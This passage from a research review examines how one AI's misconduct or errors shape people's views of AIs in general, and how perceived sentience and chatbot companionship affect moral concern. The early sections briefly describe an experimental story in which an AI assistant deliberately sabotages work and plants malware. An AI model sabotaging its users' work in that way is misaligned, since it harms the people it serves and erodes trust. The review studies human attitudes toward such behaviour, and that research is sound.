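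The researchers call this a tentative speculation, and they did not measure how similar participants thought AIs were. Comparing the two studies cannot test it either, because Study 2 made three changes at once. It gave the assistant a name, widened the group from assistants to all humans or all AIs, and had every participant rate both groups. Any of these changes could have stopped spillover among humans. The wider group seems the most likely reason, since personal assistants share a job while humans in general do not, but only an experiment that varied each change separately could confirm that.

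*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) provides better evidence, reporting 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, mostly about errors in government services. In one, 502 people read that either an algorithm or a person working for Michigan had got most of their unemployment benefit calculations wrong. They then rated how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Arkansas was to make mistakes. The average was 5.44 out of seven for the algorithm and 4.77 for the person. Participants also rated algorithms as more similar to each other than people were (5.60 against 4.46), and this perceived similarity statistically accounted for about 0.48 of the 0.67-point difference.

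That analysis is correlational, but Longoni and colleagues also manipulated similarity. In another experiment, some participants read that different contractors train the states' algorithms, which therefore have very little in common. The gap between algorithm and person shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19, which was no longer significant. This is probably the strongest support for the similarity explanation, but the instruction came close to telling participants not to generalize, so some may have just complied.

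Another weakness of the main experiments in *Algorithmic Transference* is that everyone read about a failure. Without a group who read about a success or read nothing, part of the gap could reflect what people already thought of algorithms. Longoni and colleagues partly dealt with this by telling participants in some experiments that 35 to 40% of calculations are inaccurate on average. Manoli and colleagues' neutral story provides a better comparison, but Longoni and colleagues add evidence about the cause.

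Longoni and colleagues' findings agree only partly with those of Study 1. They found an asymmetry between algorithms and people doing the same narrow job, whereas Study 1 found no significant asymmetry between chatbot assistants and human assistants. Manoli and colleagues suggest that personal assistants are a homogeneous enough category for spillover to occur, but it is unclear why people who calculate benefits would not be one too. Perhaps mistakes and deliberate sabotage differ in how they cause spillover, or perhaps Study 1 missed a real but smaller asymmetry.

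Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose another explanation in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. In four experiments, they again found that people generalize more from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, which they attribute to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. Both explanations could be true. Pointing out the differences between AIs should help if people think all AIs are the same, but showing that someone has fixed the fault should help more if people think AIs never learn.

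People can tell AIs apart when asked about them one by one. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Ladak and colleagues had people rate 14 AIs. A Roomba vacuum cleaner scored lowest on both moral agency and moral patiency, a self-driving Tesla highest on moral agency, and a robot pet called Jennie highest on moral patiency. The similarity explanation could still hold, because a question about "AIs, in general" prompts people to think of a single category. But these ratings suggest that the effect might be smaller if participants rated particular systems, such as the chatbot they use themselves.

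People may also generalize from one AI to others without believing that AIs are alike. Someone who has known hundreds of people but few AIs can reasonably learn more about AIs from one example than about people from one more person. Manoli and colleagues also mention that people may lack the experience to have stable views of AIs. If inexperience is the cause, the double standard might be partly rational, and it should shrink as people use more AI systems. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compares how people carry beliefs about accuracy from one task to another with the rational standard given by probability theory. It is much harder to say how far one AI's sabotage should change anyone's view of whether other AIs deserve respect.

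### Exclusions, power and the single story

The researchers excluded from their analyses 17% of the people recruited for Study 1 and 21% of those recruited for Study 2, many of whom had failed a check that asked whether the assistant was a human or an AI. They set the exclusion rules before seeing the results, but acknowledge that the remaining sample may be unusually attentive.

The exclusions may also have been uneven. In both studies, the group that read about a well-behaved human was the smallest (160 and 149 people), and the group that read about a well-behaved AI was the largest (193 and 183). If the groups started out about equal, far more people dropped out of the first group than the second, perhaps because an assistant who "does math calculations" sounds like a machine. Random assignment makes groups comparable only if similar people remain in each, so this could have distorted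 the baseline for humans. But the group sizes could instead have differed by chance from the start.

The exclusions also left Study 2 with a 75% chance of detecting an effect of the small size the researchers had planned for, below the usual target of 80% for statistical power. Low power is a reason to doubt a finding of no effect, such as the absence of spillover among humans. It is less of a problem for the asymmetry in negative agency, which the study detected easily.

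The use of a single story is a more serious limitation. Both studies used the same office and, in the immoral version, the same sabotage, so it is impossible to separate the effect of AI misconduct from the effect of this particular plot. Ezal's motive, wanting an excuse to fall behind, is also distinctly human. People may find it unremarkable in an employee but bizarre in a computer program, and a bizarre event might well change their opinions more. The studies did not include good deeds, and they measured opinions only right after the story. Recruiting participants through Prolific matters less in a randomized experiment than in a survey.

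Nobody appears to have repeated the two experiments directly. The experiments by Dai and colleagues support the general pattern, but they concern errors rather than immorality. No later study seems to have tested whether the loss of patiency replicates. Pauketat mentions a Sentience Institute project on spillover in interactions with robots in Japan but gives no results.

### Advice for designers

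Manoli and colleagues recommend that designers make AIs competent and less prone to error, give them a warmer manner, and have them apologize for mistakes. They also want designers to be open about AI's imperfections and to explain that different kinds of AI have different abilities and uses.

Only the last of these has direct experimental support, from an experiment where Longoni and colleagues described algorithms as varied. General education about AI seems less promising. In the same research, people who scored well on a test of AI knowledge generalized as much as those who scored badly, and 202 people with a background in technology, as people usually do, generalized more about algorithms than about humans.

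The case for warmth is weak. Manoli and colleagues think Ezal's name may have made people more lenient towards that AI, but spillover to other AIs was about as large as with the unnamed chatbot. The research they cite on apologies concerns trust in the AI that made the mistake, so it doesn't show whether an apology protects other AIs. Most of the advice also concerns mistakes, whereas the experiments tested deliberate wrongdoing. Although an apology for a wrong answer is easy to accept, one for planting malware might only confirm that the AI did it deliberately.

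Longoni and colleagues add human oversight as another option. Participants who had read about a failed algorithm rated the next one as less likely to err if a person would make the final decision (4.30 versus 5.39). This may not show that oversight limits spillover, because people could reasonably expect fewer errors from any system with a human check, whatever they had heard about other algorithms.

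Telling users that AIs differ is good advice only when they do. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies get their algorithms from many sources, so a fault in one is weak evidence of faults in the others. But two chatbots built on the same underlying model may share its faults, so it is sensible for a user to become wary of both after one misbehaves.

Designers also have limited control over the problem. If one company's AI can damage the reputation of every AI, careful companies will bear some of the harm from a careless company's failures. Economists call this a spillover, and it is a better argument for industry-wide safety standards than for friendlier chatbots.

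## How perceived sentience and companionship affect moral concern for AI

In the Ezal experiments, participants felt less moral concern for AIs in general after one AI misbehaved. Two later papers by Manoli and her colleagues, both from the CHI conference in April 2026, examine what might increase that concern. One tests whether people care more about AIs after reading about an AI that has feelings. The other studies people who talk to a chatbot for hours every week, many of whom have become attached to it.

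### Separating sentience from autonomy

Stories about AI tend to give machines both feelings and a will of their own, as with the android Data in *Star Trek*. Research has often combined the two as well. In Chernyak and Gary's study, the robot dog seemed more sentient to children when it appeared to move by itself. If people care about such a machine, it is hard to tell whether they are responding to its apparent feelings or its apparent autonomy.

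Pauketat, Daniel Shank, Manoli and Anthis try to separate autonomy from sentience in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. Autonomy here means the capacity to govern oneself, and sentience covers both sensing and feeling. Their three pilot studies, with 374 people, showed that the public also mixes these ideas, counting free will as part of sentience along with emotions and self-awareness.

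The four main experiments included 2,702 US adults recruited through Prolific. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" with much the same job as Ezal. The autonomous version switches itself on when a cool breeze enters the room, then stops its calculations to read about wind and heat, while the non-autonomous version stays off until somebody needs it. The sentient version feels intense pleasure at the breeze and remains content for a long time, while the non-sentient version feels nothing. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and ordered it to work overtime.

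The first experiment (254 people) varied only autonomy, and the second (256) only sentience. The third (741) and fourth (1,451) varied both, so that Corion had both capacities, one or neither. This matters because participants who read only that Corion has feelings may assume that it also acts on its own. The fourth experiment also removed the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", in case the words themselves prompted such assumptions.

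Few participants dropped out, and dropout was fairly even across the versions. The paper lists 114 exclusions for one group in the last experiment, but the totals show that this is a misprint for 14.

### How much each capacity mattered

The table shows the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The figures for Experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions from the published test statistics. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant.

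| Outcome | Autonomy, Exp. 1 | Autonomy, Exp. 3 | Autonomy, Exp. 4 | Sentience, Exp. 2 | Sentience, Exp. 3 | Sentience, Exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception of Corion's mind | 1.47 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 2.14 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| Moral treatment of AIs | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24* | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.14* | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| AIs may be harmful | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.32 | none* | none* |
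| Support for bans | 0.12* | none* | none* | 0.30 | −0.15 | none* |

Sentience had by far the larger effect on mind perception, but this is less informative than it looks because the mind scale includes "having feelings". Attentive participants who had just read that Corion has feelings would give a high score. The same problem affects the researchers' meta-analysis, which combined 42 effects and found an average d of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. Leaving out ratings of Corion's autonomy and sentience gave consistent results, but that analysis still included mind perception.

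According to the abstract, sentience also increased moral consideration more than autonomy did, but the difference is slight. Weighted by sample size, the average effect on moral treatment across the experiments is about 0.31 for sentience and 0.26 for autonomy, a gap of roughly one standard error. In the largest experiment, moral concern was clearly lower only when Corion had neither capacity, and it was little higher with both than with one. People seem to have more moral concern for an AI that has either feelings or independence.

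Participants read either that Corion was sentient or that it could not sense or feel anything. Without a neutral version, it is unclear whether affirming sentience raised moral concern or denying it lowered concern. The overtime story may also have contributed to the effect, because a boss's unfairness matters more if the assistant can resent it. The effect might be smaller in a story where Corion was treated well.

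Autonomy made AIs seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, though the effect was always small. Sentience did so only in Experiment 2, where participants were told nothing about Corion's autonomy and rated the sentient version as much more autonomous (d = 1.64). Sentience no longer had this effect when the later experiments specified both capacities. The researchers suggest that people fear sentient AI partly because they expect it to act independently. They also mention that ChatGPT's release might have changed attitudes between the experiments. Neither capacity had a reliable effect on support for bans.

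Participants read about one AI but answered the moral questions about robots and AIs in general, so the experiments also tested for positive spillover. Learning that a single assistant could feel made people a little more willing to say that AIs in general deserve respect and fairness.

### Accepting a story and believing in a machine

Participants gave the sentient Corion an average of 69 out of 100 for sentience, compared with 6 for the non-sentient version. They might not believe the same of a real machine. In another study, Ladak and Lucius Caviola tested a much more lifelike AI and found far more doubt that it was sentient.

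*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes a study in which participants imagined a video call in the year 2200 with Emma, a warm and friendly colleague who seems entirely human. They then learned that Emma is an AI and that all experts agree it has real feelings. Even so, 70% attributed more sentience to an ant than to Emma. Emma's sentience ratings rose only slightly when the scenario included a year of working together, gave Emma a humanlike robot body or described it as a digital replica of a human brain.

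Ladak and Caviola (2025), in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, report all five experiments, with 3,455 participants. Ratings increased most when the AI had gradually developed from a human and kept that person's memories. Emotional connection and expert endorsement also raised ratings. The averages don't show how widely people disagreed about the most advanced systems, which many rated very low and others very high.

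The results for Corion and Emma are compatible. The Corion text presents the assistant's pleasure as a fact, and participants are then asked whether it can feel. The Emma scenario presents what experts think, and participants are asked whether the feelings are "real", which leaves them free to disagree. The Corion experiments therefore show how people might respond if they accepted that an AI was sentient, while the Emma experiments suggest that many would not accept it.

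People may sometimes show moral concern for an AI without believing it is sentient. Caviola also describes an experiment with Allen in which people played a game with a version of GPT-4 that simulated suffering. They could earn more money by "harming" it, but if they did, it described its pain at length and begged them to stop. Average ratings of its capacity to suffer rose only from 9.5 to 15.1 out of 100 over the game, but participants were reluctant to harm it. Some may have held back because they thought there was a small chance it could suffer, or because they disliked behaving cruelly.

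### Heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika

Researchers cannot use imagined assistants to study what happens in a relationship that lasts for months. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of Replika, an app that lets people create an AI friend or romantic partner. All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The researchers recruited them through Prolific and social media, and interviewed 15 from each group.

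ChatGPT and Replika users mostly used the chatbots as their makers intended. When participants ranked 16 roles, "assistant" ranked highest for ChatGPT and "friend" for Replika. But "advisor" ranked high for both, and Replika users ranked "assistant" and "partner" equally. In the interviews, about half of the Replika users also used it for practical tasks such as writing, and about a third of the ChatGPT users turned to it for emotional support. One man first asked ChatGPT for medical advice about his son's chronic illness and later confided in it. A woman had two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and consulted the mentor about her relationship with the friend.

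The groups differed much more in how they saw their chatbots. The scales in the table vary in length, so d is the best way to compare rows.

| Measure | ChatGPT users | Replika users | Size of difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot has a mind | 3.81 | 5.74 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot is sentient | 2.14 | 5.43 | 1.09 |
| Emotional trust in the chatbot | 4.03 | 5.74 | 1.20 |
| Trust in the chatbot's performance | 4.49 | 4.56 | 0.05* |
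| Trust in AI in general | 4.48 | 4.89 | 0.36 |
| Moral treatment of AIs in general | 3.53 | 4.79 | 0.81 |
| Threat from AI in general | 4.41 | 3.85 | 0.26* |

Replika users gave AIs in general considerably more moral consideration than ChatGPT users did, but they did not trust their own chatbot's performance more or feel significantly less threatened by AI. They were also more likely to believe that some AI is already sentient (27.7%, against 8.9% of ChatGPT users). The 8.9% is well below the AIMS survey's 17%, though recruiting partly through Prolific may have lowered it. Heavy chatbot use is evidently not enough to make people think that AIs can feel, and the kind of relationship may matter more.

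The whole difference should not be attributed to Replika. Its users had a stronger tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things and were more likely to believe that machines can have a spirit. People who already suspect that machines have a spirit have more reason to download an AI companion. Replika users were also, on average, more depressed, less educated and about eight years older.

### From one chatbot to all AIs

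The researchers tested for spillover by correlating users' views of their own chatbot with their views of AI in general. They adjusted for AI literacy, general attitudes to AI, and the tendencies to see machines as humanlike or believe they have spirits. Most of the chatbot's perceived qualities still correlated with trust in AI, and there were many more such correlations among Replika users than among ChatGPT users. People who felt more similar to their chatbot tended to feel less threatened by AI, with correlations of −0.25 for ChatGPT and −0.32 for Replika.

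The strongest correlation was between support for rights for one's own chatbot and support for rights for AIs in general, at 0.78 among ChatGPT users and 0.72 among Replika users. But the two scales have overlapping items. One includes the statement that nobody should be able to turn off or kill the user's chatbot, and the other includes the same statement about AIs. Somebody with a firm opinion on AI rights would answer both alike, whether or not that opinion came from experience with the chatbot.

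Moral agency was an exception. ChatGPT users who thought their chatbot had a sense of right and wrong tended to trust AI more and fear it less, but among Replika users the same belief was unrelated to any view of AI in general. Perhaps they see good character as particular to their own Replika. One interviewee, a 40-year-old woman identified as P8, made a similar distinction when her Replika produced sexually violent text that gave her nightmares. She decided that "this is not them" and blamed programming that the Replikas could not control. Attachment may therefore protect a chatbot from blame when it misbehaves, but it is unclear whether this would extend to other AIs.

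### Bounded personhood

Manoli and colleagues use the term "bounded personhood" for a pattern in which people become deeply attached to a chatbot but hesitate to accept that it has real human qualities. One participant (P2), a divorced 52-year-old man, described himself as married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with it. He called it "like a person but better" and found it easier to talk to than most people. Yet he was "not ready" to believe that it truly had thoughts and emotions, or to care about its well-being as much as a human's. On AI rights, he thought humans should always come first.

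The pattern also appeared among ChatGPT users. P17, a 23-year-old engineering student, doubted that ChatGPT was alive but said deleting the app would feel like "killing it". People seem to feel this way during conversation and to doubt that the chatbot is alive when they stop to think about it.

About half of the Replika interviewees don't fit this description, since they thought Replika's human qualities were genuine. Each group had only 15 people, so the interviews are good evidence that bounded personhood exists but cannot show how common it is.

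The researchers offer several explanations. Users may want to preserve a special status for humans, or they may feel ashamed of the relationship and play it down. Denying that the chatbot is a person also keeps the relationship convenient. One woman begged her Replika to forgive her after a painful quarrel and then erased the conversation from its memory, which would be harder to do to someone whose consent mattered.

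People can feel a duty towards a chatbot even when they are unsure about its nature. P8 asked what ethical obligations she had as the partner with a body, and she backed up her Replika's chats at least once a month to preserve its memories. This looks like moral concern, though only for one companion. Interviewees were less generous about AI rights. Those who used Replika for companionship were more open to them, but about half of all interviewees valued AI rights mainly as a way to protect people, for example from becoming cruel through abusing machines. High scores for moral treatment of AI may therefore partly reflect concern for humans.

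### Does attachment extend moral concern?

Manoli and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations may reflect attitudes users had before they used the chatbot. Testing the 2023 review's proposal that friendly contact could improve attitudes to AI requires studies that assign the contact at random.

The closest evidence comes from two trials by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of a language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In one trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation. Participants with the warmer versions became more attached, and after four weeks their belief that AI in general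 is conscious was about five points higher on a 100-point scale. A single conversation did not have this effect.

Because the trials randomly assigned participants, they are much better evidence than the survey that a relationship with one chatbot can change beliefs about AI as a whole. But they measured belief in consciousness, not moral concern, and that belief changed only slightly. In the second Corion experiment, a 63-point increase in perceived sentience came with an increase in moral treatment of only about 0.25 standard deviations. If the same ratio held in the trials, a five-point increase in belief would raise moral treatment by about 0.02 standard deviations, which hardly anyone would notice. This comparison is rough because the Corion rating was about a single AI, while the trials asked about AI in general. Attachment could also increase moral concern without changing what people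 believe about AI minds.

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied whether people's views of one chatbot carry over to another. They asked 110 users of the companion apps Replika or Character.AI to talk once a week to a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Participants' views of their own companion predicted their views of the new chatbot, and the two sets of views became more alike from the third week. This could be spillover, or some people may rate every chatbot generously. About a quarter of the participants left before the last week, and those who stayed may have liked the new chatbot more. The study did not measure moral concern.

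The influence may also run the other way, from perceiving a mind to wanting a companion. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) divided 46 people into two groups. They told one group that a Replika called Jackie had a deep mind and emotions, and the other that Jackie was a program without them. After a 15-minute chat, the group told that Jackie had a mind saw more potential for a close, coordinated bond with Jackie. The paper's text reports a difference of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, but its other statistics imply about 0.84. The description made no clear difference to whether participants thought Jackie could inspire or fulfil them. It also had only a weak effect on whether they thought Jackie had a mind, so the result needs a larger replication.

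If influence runs in both directions, the correlations among Replika users could reflect both the effects of attachment and the beliefs that made them want a companion. Manoli and colleagues call for experiments that randomly vary the type of chatbot interaction and then measure trust in AI. If these experiments also included the researchers' own questions about the moral treatment of AIs, they would directly test whether attachment to one chatbot leads people to care about other chatbots.
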